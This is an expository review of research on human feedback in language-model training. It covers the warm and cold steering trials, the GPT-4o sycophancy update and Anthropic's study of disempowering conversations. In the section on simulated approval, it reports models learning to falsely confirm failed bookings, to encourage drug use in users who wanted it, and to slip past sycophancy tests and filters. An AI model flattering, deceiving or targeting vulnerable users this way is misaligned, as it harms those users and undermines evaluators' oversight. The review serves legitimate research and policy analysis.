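Hannah Rose Kirk's next large project didn't need an AI company as a partner. By 2025 she was also working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot behaves as if it wants a relationship, by joking, expressing emotion or claiming to have had experiences.

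The researchers could have asked a model to be warmer, but a participant might then ask it to stop. They changed its internal calculations instead. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, *h*. At layer 31 of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the researchers added a fixed list of numbers, *v*, called a steering vector:

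$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

With λ = 1 the model became very warm, with λ = −1 it became cold and formal, and with λ = 0 it behaved as usual. The trials also used 0.5 and −0.5.

A method based on DPO produced *v*. Language models wrote thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. Ordinary DPO would have adjusted the whole model to favour the first kind, but this method adjusted only *v*, so that adding it made the first kind more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. Eight H200 graphics processors were enough for this training. In simulated tests where users demanded a different style, the relationship-seeking score moved by less than 0.25 points out of 10 with strong steering, compared with about four points with written instructions.

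An initial test with 297 people confirmed that participants noticed the differences between versions and that the model remained coherent. Then 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census, signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotions and personal lives, and half debated government policy. A separate group of 1,506 had a single conversation and answered questions roughly a month later. Participants earned £12 an hour plus weekly bonuses. Of the 1,996 who started the month of conversations, 91% finished, a far higher share than in the ChatGPT trial. The bonuses and free weekends may have helped, and participants could miss one session a week.

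The table compares the two warmer versions with the two colder ones. All the scales run from 0 to 100.

| Participants' answers | Difference for warmer versions |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| The AI was more a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
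| AI systems are conscious or have feelings | +4.9 |

Warmth didn't improve people's emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% interval of ±0.05 standard deviations, so the trial would probably have detected even a small average benefit. Most effects peaked at λ = 0.5 and were weaker at 1, where the model seems to have put some people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same behaviour and found that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as their own model at λ = 0.28.

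A single session would have overstated how much more engaging people found the warmer versions. In the first conversation, participants rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4, partly because people had grown to like the colder versions. A reward model trained on first-day ratings, which are closest to what annotators usually give, would reward warmth almost three times as much as one trained on last-day ratings.

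Over the same month, participants became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warmer versions. About 23% of people liked the AI less over time but minded stopping more. The researchers call this a sign of dependency, and estimate that one more person in every 23 would show it after using a warm version instead of a cold one. That estimate is less reliable than the others because it counts only whether each person's ratings rose or fell, and because sadness increased mainly in the final week, when everyone was about to lose access.

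The steering changed sycophancy as well as warmth. In a benchmark test, the model gave sycophantic answers 37% of the time at λ = −1.5 and 89% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range, but people with a warm version probably also had one that agreed with them more, so the experiment can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

### Money, access and independence

| | PRISM | OpenAI and MIT trial | Long-exposure trials |
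|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 2,539 enrolled, 981 completed | 2,028 for a month, 1,506 for one session |
| Time per person | 70 minutes | 28 days | 4 weeks of weekdays, or one session |
| Pay | About £15,750 in total | $98,100 to those who completed | £12 an hour plus bonuses |
| Model access | 21 models through their normal interfaces | ChatGPT, with accounts set up by OpenAI | An open model that the researchers altered |
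| Review | Ethics board, led by Oxford | Commercial board | The institute's own process and an Oxford committee |

The month-long group in the UK rated 37,556 conversations. If each conversation took five to ten minutes, participants' pay would come to between £38,000 and £75,000, not counting the surveys, the bonuses and the other groups. That is more than a student can afford. The work would also take a student too long, since data collection for all the UK studies lasted almost twelve weeks, nearly the whole of a three-month thesis. PRISM is closer to what a university can manage unaided, since a doctoral student led it and paying its participants cost about sixty times as much as paying Kompatscher's ten.

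A smaller, cheaper trial would have been much less informative. Over the month, the 95% interval for the difference in engagement ran from 5.4 to 9.5 points. With a hundredth of the participants, or about 20 people, the interval would have been ten times as wide, from about −13 to 28. A trial of that size, typical of the studies Muslimani and Taylor surveyed, couldn't have shown whether people preferred the warm versions.

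Both month-long trials passed ethics review, although they concerned loneliness and emotional dependence. Participants in the UK trial could press a button to end a conversation and report harm, and the researchers gave them information about human–AI relationships at the end. Both trials were limited to adults, and neither specifically recruited vulnerable people, whom both teams mention as a particular concern. The trials therefore provide less evidence about the people who may be most at risk than about other adults.

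PRISM's team accepted money from Meta and credits from companies whose models it ranked, and two of its authors worked at Meta and Cohere. The support doesn't seem to have biased the results in the donors' favour. OpenAI was among the donors, yet its models did significantly worse than on Chatbot Arena. The ratings are public, so anyone who suspects bias can recalculate the ranking.

MIT's researchers gained access to a product they could not have modified themselves, and the results included unflattering ones about heavy use. In exchange, they shared control of the trial with OpenAI, whose product they were testing, and readers have to trust OpenAI for the platform findings.

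The UK team kept control of its model and published its code and data, but to do so it had to use an open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones. It also had no data on how people behave when they aren't paid to talk. The team was independent of companies but had government backing, which might influence the choice of questions in other ways.

Neither month-long trial used participants' judgements to train a new model. The UK trials show that ratings change over a month, but it is still unknown whether a model trained on the later ratings would be better for its users.

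## What companies learn from their own users' ratings

Companies already use ratings from the public to train and test their models. ChatGPT and Claude both have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and companies get these ratings for free, while they have to pay annotators. Users also know what they wanted from an answer, which an annotator can only guess. But users have a personal stake in the answer, and someone who asks whether they treated a friend badly may give a thumbs-up to the model for saying they didn't.

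### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

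OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, called it "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company trains and tests its updates.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

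A simple weighted average shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward is

$$R = w\,r_{\text{main}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{users}}$$

where *w* is the weight on the main signal. OpenAI hasn't published its weights or scores, so the numbers below are only for illustration.

| Answer | Main signal | Users' clicks | Total when *w* = 0.8 | Total when *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
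| Flattering | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Both signals score the answers exactly as before, but the flattering answer now has the higher total, so training makes it more likely.

The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company described its diagnosis as an early assessment, and outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

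### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. The company's safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so a model that was too agreeable in ordinary conversation could pass them.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the behaviour of a small number of users who tried the new version with that of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it. But the test measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which were also part of the training reward. If flattery gets more thumbs-up clicks, it raises both the reward and the test result. Gao and colleagues could detect over-optimisation because a separate model scored the answers, but OpenAI's A/B test had no comparable independent check.

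The people who tried the model by hand came closest to finding the fault. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI was already studying emotional reliance, including in its trial with MIT, so a shortage of research doesn't explain the decision. But the company had not made that work part of its release process. Although it had the users, data and researchers, nobody had to answer the relevant question before the release.

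After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI published both explanations within days of the withdrawal, so they are evidence of what it intended rather than what it later did.

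The April update is also in tension with OpenAI's insistence on consent in its trial with MIT. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce the update in advance. Although the update was a product release rather than an experiment, it exposed far more people to a possible emotional effect than the trial had.

### Claude conversations that may weaken users' judgement

The largest public study of how users rate such behaviour comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had academic affiliations, including the University of Toronto.

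The researchers looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't really their own, or with actions that went against their values. They called this disempowerment. A transcript seldom reveals a person's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, if Claude writes a message ending a relationship and the user sends it unchanged, the transcript may not show whether the message expressed what the user wanted.

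A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of risk. It also summarized each one, and the software grouped the summaries by similarity so that the researchers could study patterns without reading anyone's conversation.

| Type of risk | Example | Share rated severe |
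|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms that government agents are following the user | 1 in 1,300 |
| Borrowed moral judgements | Claude calls a partner "toxic" and prescribes a break-up | 1 in 2,100 |
| Delegated actions | Claude scripts a user's romantic messages word for word | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases of any type made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1% of those about software. Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Users mostly asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and seldom objected to the answers.

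These rates are approximate. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of the person's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The initial filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for all three types of risk and in every subject area, so differences in topic don't explain it.

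The pattern changed when a conversation contained signs that harm had already happened. Users gave fewer thumbs-up ratings than average if they seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. This is partly a result of the method, since the model often identified such cases from signs of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to praise it. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average. Someone who believes a false answer has no reason to mark it down, so more ratings from the same person wouldn't correct the error.

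Anthropic warns that users who rate conversations may not be typical, and that they tend to rate especially good or bad ones. This selection also affects the trend over time. The share of rated conversations that were risky rose during 2025, most sharply around June, soon after Anthropic released new models. But users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. They may also have sent fewer ratings about simple mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would raise the risky share.

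### Testing Anthropic's reward model

High ratings don't prove that training on them makes a model worse. Sharma and colleagues came closer to showing whether it does by testing a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which a model might take over someone's judgement, and kept the 360 most likely to lead to this. They then generated 32 answers to each and used best-of-*n* sampling to see which kind the reward model scored highest.

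Choosing the highest-scoring answer did not much change how common disempowering answers were. The researchers also tried two artificial selectors, one that always avoided such answers and one that always picked them. These produced very different results, so the 32 answers varied enough for the choice of selector to matter, and the reward model's scores only weakly favored or penalized disempowering ones.

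This result is better than expected from the raw clicks. It fits OpenAI's account, in which the main reward signal restrained sycophancy and the clicks weakened that signal. But the prompts were artificial, the program that labelled the answers was inconsistent, and the researchers didn't train a new model on either signal.

Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they could not see whether someone returned a week later with a worse problem. They found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of the December conversations (about 720), and signs of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018% (about 270). Both counts exclude anyone who was harmed but didn't mention it in the same conversation. The study had no comparison group, so the researchers can't say what these people would have believed or done without Claude. They recommend interviews,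 randomised trials and studies that follow users over several conversations.

### Training a model on simulated approval

Researchers outside the companies can train a model on approval, but they need a source of that approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used language models to simulate users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The team included researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Washington and MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research.

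The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs two answers to the same prompt, but users normally rate one answer at a time. They therefore used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate examples of good and bad answers. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and KTO then made the best-rated behaviour more likely and the worst-rated less likely. The next round began with the updated model.

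The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky choices and politics. In the booking task, the software failed and the simulated users couldn't see the error. They gave poor ratings when the model reported it, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In the therapy task, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training. Problematic behaviour also increased in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

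At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy task more realistic by giving most users better judgement. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In a simplified case where the 2% approve only of harmful advice and the other 98% only of good advice, a model that gave everyone good advice would get 98% approval, but one that tailored its advice to each user could get 100%.

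| Behaviour | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Harmful advice for everyone | 0% | 100% | 2% |
| Harmful advice only for the 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An A/B test like OpenAI's would record the change from the first row to the third as a small improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the change, because the model scored about the same on them before and after training with 2% vulnerable users.

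Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by mixing in safety data during training, but this did little even when it made up 75% of the data. They also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the policy learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which was harder for the filter to recognise.

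The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers. It can't show how many real users would, because the researchers wrote that behaviour into the simulation and chose the 2% figure themselves. The ratings of Claude make it more plausible that some would, since real people favoured conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. But those ratings don't measure how many people would reward encouragement to take drugs.

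Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly releasing new versions to real users and collecting their ratings would have been very costly, and might have been unethical with these subjects. More computing power would have solved neither problem. They already had free access to commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the use of a non-profit's computing cluster, but they would still have needed a product with users and permission to give some of those users a model that might harm them.

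### What flattery does to people

Myra Cheng, a doctoral student at Stanford, led the most direct test of how flattering AI answers affect people, published in *Science*. She was motivated partly by seeing students use AI to make decisions about their relationships, according to *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first checked how common flattery was in 11 models. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster was wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the person's actions or plans about 48 percentage points more often than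 human advisers, who did so 39% of the time.

The researchers used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, several months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. This earlier version had sided with the person at fault in all four Reddit disputes they chose for their first experiments, so flattery was not confined to the withdrawn version.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being the person at fault in one of those disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a version of the model instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

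| Measure, from 1 to 7 | Change with flattery, imagined conflicts | Change with flattery, real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 and +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.45 and −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effect was smaller when the conflict was real, as one might expect, since people already had an opinion about it. Even so, people who had talked to the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use it again. In one experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they were told an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much as when they thought a person had written it.

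The design can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Nobody received a neutral answer, because the researchers found that people often took neutral answers as support. The gap of 1.04 points could mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. This hardly matters for choosing between two kinds of model, but it does matter for measuring how much harm flattery causes by itself.

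Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do straight after one conversation, so they don't know whether anyone later apologised. They didn't use the participants' ratings to train a model, so they could show that people prefer a flattering model, but not whether training on that preference produces more flattery.

Money wasn't a major obstacle. In their 2025 preprint, which covers two of the experiments, Cheng and colleagues report paying participants $2.50 for a 12-minute survey and $4 for the 20-minute live study. That comes to about $5,200 for the 1,604 people in the final samples, not counting platform fees or payments to people they screened out. Stanford's review board approved the work, and everyone in the live study learned afterwards that the researchers had chosen the model's opinion in advance.

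The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts, such as leaving someone out, to limit participants' distress and avoid sensitive disclosures. In the Claude data, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis or abuse. The university experiment can establish cause and effect for people with everyday disagreements, while Anthropic can observe people in much greater trouble, but only through transcripts.

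### What companies publish and what outsiders can see

| | OpenAI's update | Sharma and colleagues | Williams and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the approval | ChatGPT users | Claude users | Language models | Paid participants |
| Trained a model on that approval | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compared versions in an experiment | A small A/B test, results unpublished | No | Yes, in simulation | Yes, with random assignment |
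| Published effects on people afterwards | None | Only signs within the same conversation | None | Intentions straight after the session |

The four sources partly support one another. Real users give high ratings to some conversations that may mislead them, randomly assigned participants prefer flattery, and a model trained on simulated approval learns to exploit it. OpenAI's update suggests something similar can happen in a real product. But no published study trains a model on real users' approval, varies how much weight that approval gets in training, and then follows the same users. A company could run such a study on its own product if users agreed to take part.

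Outsiders also see only the evidence that companies choose to collect and release. OpenAI explained the April update after many people had noticed what was wrong. If its testers had stopped the release, the public might never have learned that the clicks had contributed to the problem. The explanation includes no A/B results, so outsiders can't check how strongly users preferred the flattering version. Companies do sometimes volunteer bad news. Anthropic released *Who's in Charge?*, a study that reflects badly on its own product, and ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it in 2026.

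Privacy is the clearest reason for companies not to release the conversations themselves. People tell chatbots about abuse, illness and suicidal thoughts, and removing a name doesn't necessarily hide who wrote such a conversation. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. It could study a whole year only by using conversations that users had rated, because giving a thumbs up or down shares the full text with the company, which stores it for longer. These restrictions protect users, but they also prevent Anthropic's own researchers from following individual users over time.

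Competition is probably another reason for withholding this information, though OpenAI doesn't mention it in either of its two explanations, nor does Anthropic in the summary of its study. A rival could learn from how much weight OpenAI gives each reward signal, or from data on which answers keep people coming back. Privacy can't justify withholding the weights, since they contain nothing about any individual, and it is a weaker reason for withholding A/B test totals than for withholding transcripts.

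In these projects, outside researchers' access depended on what each company offered. The Claude study's academic co-authors supervised it and helped write the paper, while Sharma, then at Anthropic, did all the analysis. MIT's researchers received conversations only from the joint trial. Williams and Cheng needed no such partnership because anyone can pay to send prompts to a commercial model, but this gave them access only to the model's answers, not to its users.

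Sharma and colleagues published the prompts their software used to rate conversations, so another company could apply the same definitions to its own product. A company could also run an outside researcher's prompts on its data and return only the totals. This would keep the transcripts private and let the researcher choose the question, but the researcher would still have to trust the company to run the analysis correctly.

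Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests of models' behaviour, including sycophancy, before release. An outside auditor could test for sycophancy without user data by sending a new model the same 2,000 Reddit posts and counting how often it sides with the person at fault. Such a test might have exposed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update before its release. It would probably miss a model that misleads only 2% of its users, because the auditor's prompts might not contain the personal details that trigger the behaviour.

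## Questions that neither universities nor companies cover well

Researchers outside a company can't train its commercial model on users' approval and then follow those users, and companies that could do this haven't published such a study. Other questions about human feedback may be neglected in the same way. A question can reasonably be counted among them if published research agendas list it as important, a typical university project lacks something needed to study it, and the companies that have what's needed publish little on it.

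Most of the research agenda comes from two surveys. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) covers each stage of training and separates the problems that better methods could solve from those that would remain in any form of RLHF. The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues covers annotators' psychology more fully. Five of the questions they list seem to be ones that neither universities nor companies cover well.

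| Question | What a typical university project lacks | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| How do annotators' instructions, pay and fatigue affect a deployed model? | Control over working conditions, and a deployed model to retrain | Developers and their annotation suppliers |
| Do the gains from richer feedback survive on large models? | Enough compute for the largest models | Developers |
| How does preference data age? | Comparable judgements from several years | Developers that regularly buy new data |
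| How should experts give feedback on tasks lasting hours or days? | Money for thousands of expert hours | Developers |
| What is lost when disagreement is averaged away? | Many judgements of the same answers | Meta, which has published them |

### Instructions, pay and fatigue

In 2023, Casper and colleagues knew of no public research on how the wording of annotators' instructions affects the resulting model. Developers clearly think instructions matter. Coyne recounts that the InstructGPT researchers wrote the instructions themselves, settled difficult cases with annotators in a shared chat room, and said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

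Some companies publish their instructions for annotators. Nvidia's instructions for its dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) include a long list of tasks to skip. But readers can't tell from one set of instructions what data a different set would have produced.

Recent studies have come closer to an answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially when the training data was well structured, verified and guided by clear annotation protocols, but it doesn't separate the effect of the protocols from that of the verification. *AIR* (2025) tests guidelines of different complexity, but with language models as the annotators.

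Outsiders can also recruit annotators similar to a company's. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) recruited 400 people from the Global South, where technology companies often hire annotators, and paid them an average of $15 an hour to choose between research summaries. Another team could recruit similar people and give half of them different instructions. At AlpacaFarm's rate of 30 cents per comparison, 10,000 comparisons under each set of instructions would cost $6,000, and comparing the two resulting models to within one percentage point would cost another $2,900. A doctoral student with a modest grant could do this with a small model. But nobody outside a company can repeat the training of a deployed model, with all its later stages, under the alternative instructions.

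Pay is harder to study from outside a company. Companies often pay annotators per example, which rewards them for hurrying. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models this mathematically as a contract between a company and a worker whose effort it can't see. The company can't just mark the work, because two careful annotators may prefer different answers. It also can't judge one person's effort from the finished model, which reflects everyone's labels and arrives much later. The paper instead proposes contracts based on a monitoring signal. Testing how such a contract affects a deployed model would require a company willing to vary its annotators' pay.

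Kaufmann and colleagues call the effect of fatigue and question order on annotators' reliability "a vital area for future research". The most detailed proposal since then comes from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They consider annotators whose judgement shifts under sustained stress, and they explain why collecting more labels might not help. In a simple version of their model, a share *q* of the judgements comes from annotators under strain, so the preference that the reward model learns is

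$$p = (1-q)\,p_{\text{rested}} + q\,p_{\text{strained}}$$

Suppose rested annotators prefer answer *A* 70% of the time, strained annotators prefer it 40% of the time, and half the judgements come from each state. The overall preference for *A* will be 55%, and the gap between the two answers' reward scores will be 0.20 instead of the 0.85 that rested annotators alone would produce. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same workplace would make the 55% estimate more precise but wouldn't move it towards 70%. If strain pushed some people towards *A* and others away from it, the effects would largely cancel.

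So far this is a hypothesis. Most public evidence about strain comes from workers who moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare answers. Public datasets seldom record workload, breaks or what an annotator read beforehand. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions and a pilot study, and acknowledge that some of the tests need companies' private data.

### Richer feedback on large models

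A comparison shows which answer someone prefers but not by how much. Casper and colleagues give an example in which annotators always value one kind of behaviour at 1. They value another at 10 when they notice its merits, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. The first kind wins 60% of comparisons, although the second averages 4. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz et al.) likewise describes pairwise comparison as a very limited way to give feedback.

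Several later studies have found that richer feedback helps. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked four annotators to highlight the passages they liked or disliked in long answers and tick reasons for each choice. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite produced a training pair, with the later version as the preferred answer.

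Researchers trained the same model on different kinds of pairs and had people compare the results. The scores below are Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

| Training pairs | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1383 |
| Two ordinary answers that a person compared | 1465 |
| An answer before and after its first correction | 1525 |
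| An answer before and after all its corrections | 1612 |
| Every step from the original to the final version | 1634 |

The full method's model rates 169 points above the model trained on ordinary comparisons, so it should win about 73% of the time. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of about 51% to 81%. A larger number of training pairs doesn't explain the gap, because the rating was still 1620 when the step-by-step pairs were cut to the same number as the ordinary comparisons.

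Asking people to explain their reactions added only 9% to the time they spent. Marking passages and comparing two answers took 455 seconds on average, compared with 419 seconds for the comparison alone. The increase was small because people already had to read both answers carefully.

Other feedback formats have shown gains too. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) found that training on rankings of several answers consistently beat methods that use only pairs. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), five-point ratings reduced toxicity 22% more than yes-or-no ratings did.

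Tang and Feng used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Ali and colleagues used models with 1 to 14 billion. CH-Wang and colleagues say it is unknown whether their method would improve the strongest models. A stronger model might produce fewer passages that annotators can easily fault, leaving less to gain, but it might also make better use of each correction.

A lack of computing power explains only part of this gap. Two of CH-Wang's co-authors worked at Microsoft, which has far more computing power than the experiment needed. The UK researchers who made a chatbot warmer or colder trained their steering vector for a 70-billion-parameter model on eight processors, so a well-equipped university group could probably test some forms of richer feedback at that size. Such a group would be unable to run only the test on the largest commercial models.

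At Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected people's written feedback and edits for *HelpSteer3*, then used them to train one model to criticise drafts and another to revise them. Generating more drafts, criticisms and revisions improved the final answers. That improvement came from using more computation for each answer, so it doesn't show whether written feedback is better than comparisons for training the original model.

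### How preference data ages

Preference data can go out of date when models or people change. According to Casper and colleagues, developers usually collect fresh labels at intervals as training moves the policy away from the answers annotators judged. Collecting them too often wastes money, and waiting too long risks over-optimisation. People may also come to expect more from a chatbot, or tire of a style they once liked.

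The best evidence on older data comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study with a different purpose. The researchers invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. They had trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the preferences PRISM collected in 2023. Participants then talked to four versions without knowing which was which: the original model, one trained on everyone's preferences, one also adapted to the individual, and one given a written description of the person.

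People preferred both versions trained on PRISM data to the original model. Judgements of answers from 2023 models could therefore still improve a model that Meta released the following year. This is only weak evidence that the data had aged well, because the researchers didn't train another version on new judgements. The tuned models also became wordier and more sycophantic, and did more to build a relationship with the user. Participants may have preferred those traits in a short session without benefiting from them.

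To measure directly how the data ages, researchers could put the same prompts to current models, collect new comparisons, and train one copy of a model on the old data and another on the new. Participants in *PRISM-X* took 52 minutes on average and earned £12 an hour, or about £5,500 in total, so money is a smaller obstacle than time. A student starting from nothing would have to wait years for the data to age, but one who starts with PRISM can use Kirk and colleagues' new dataset, which links each person's answers across the two years.

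Two snapshots can't show how quickly preference data loses its value. A developer that buys this data in regular batches could train on batches of different ages and compare the results. No company seems to have published such a comparison for a deployed model.

### Expert feedback on long tasks

Judgements of long tasks are expensive. If an expert needs two hours to check one analysis, comparing two analyses takes four hours. At $100 an hour, 1,000 comparisons would cost $400,000 and take 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers with a fixed budget must choose between many short examples and fewer long ones, which makes RLHF less effective for long conversations.

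More time doesn't guarantee better judgement either. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people evaluating a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that RLHF without assistance is limited to tasks people can reliably judge. Debate experiments and others on answers that people can't check address part of this problem, but they mostly use questions that take minutes.

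Public datasets tend to avoid work that requires expertise. The instructions for *HelpSteer3-Preference* tell annotators to skip tasks outside set length limits, tasks beyond the model's ability, and requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. These rules are sensible for a general dataset, since a wrong judgement about medical advice could do harm, but they exclude much of the work for which expert judgement would be most useful.

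An expert could judge only the finished work, check every stage or inspect a sample. Judging the finished work is simplest, but it shows little about where a long project went wrong. Checking each step has helped with mathematics problems, although a step in a legal or scientific project may look reasonable until a later result exposes the mistake. CH-Wang's method suggests another option, which is to have the expert mark many passages, as this takes little extra time for someone who has already spent two hours reading. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these approaches on work that takes a day or more.

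A university could run a small pilot with its own specialists. Thirty experts working eight hours each at $100 an hour would cost $24,000. The pilot could show which method finds more errors, but 240 hours would yield only 60 four-hour comparisons, far too few to train a reward model in the usual way. Companies have larger budgets, but they have published less on this question than on any of the other candidates.

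### Disagreement no longer belongs on the list

Casper and colleagues warned that training a single reward model on people who disagree lets the majority's preferences override the minority's. Since then, university researchers have measured some of the consequences. In the study by Ali and colleagues, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five answers to prompts about gender. Participants gave different ratings to the same answer in about 85% of cases. The researchers handled the disagreements in five ways, trained seven models on each version of the data and measured how much less toxic the models became.

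| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| The first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Averaging preserved about 95% of the reduction, while majority voting preserved two thirds. Averaging and using the first rating both kept one label per answer, so the amount of data can't explain why averaging did better. Having less data may explain the poor result for unanimous ratings, which probably left only about 260 of the 1,761 answers.

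Toxicity is an incomplete measure of what is lost by averaging people's preferences, since a model can become less toxic overall while serving a minority badly. *PRISM-X* comes closer to measuring that loss because participants judged the models for themselves. Adapting the model to each person brought only a marginal improvement over training on everyone's preferences together. Each person had supplied little data, so adaptation might help more with more information about each person.

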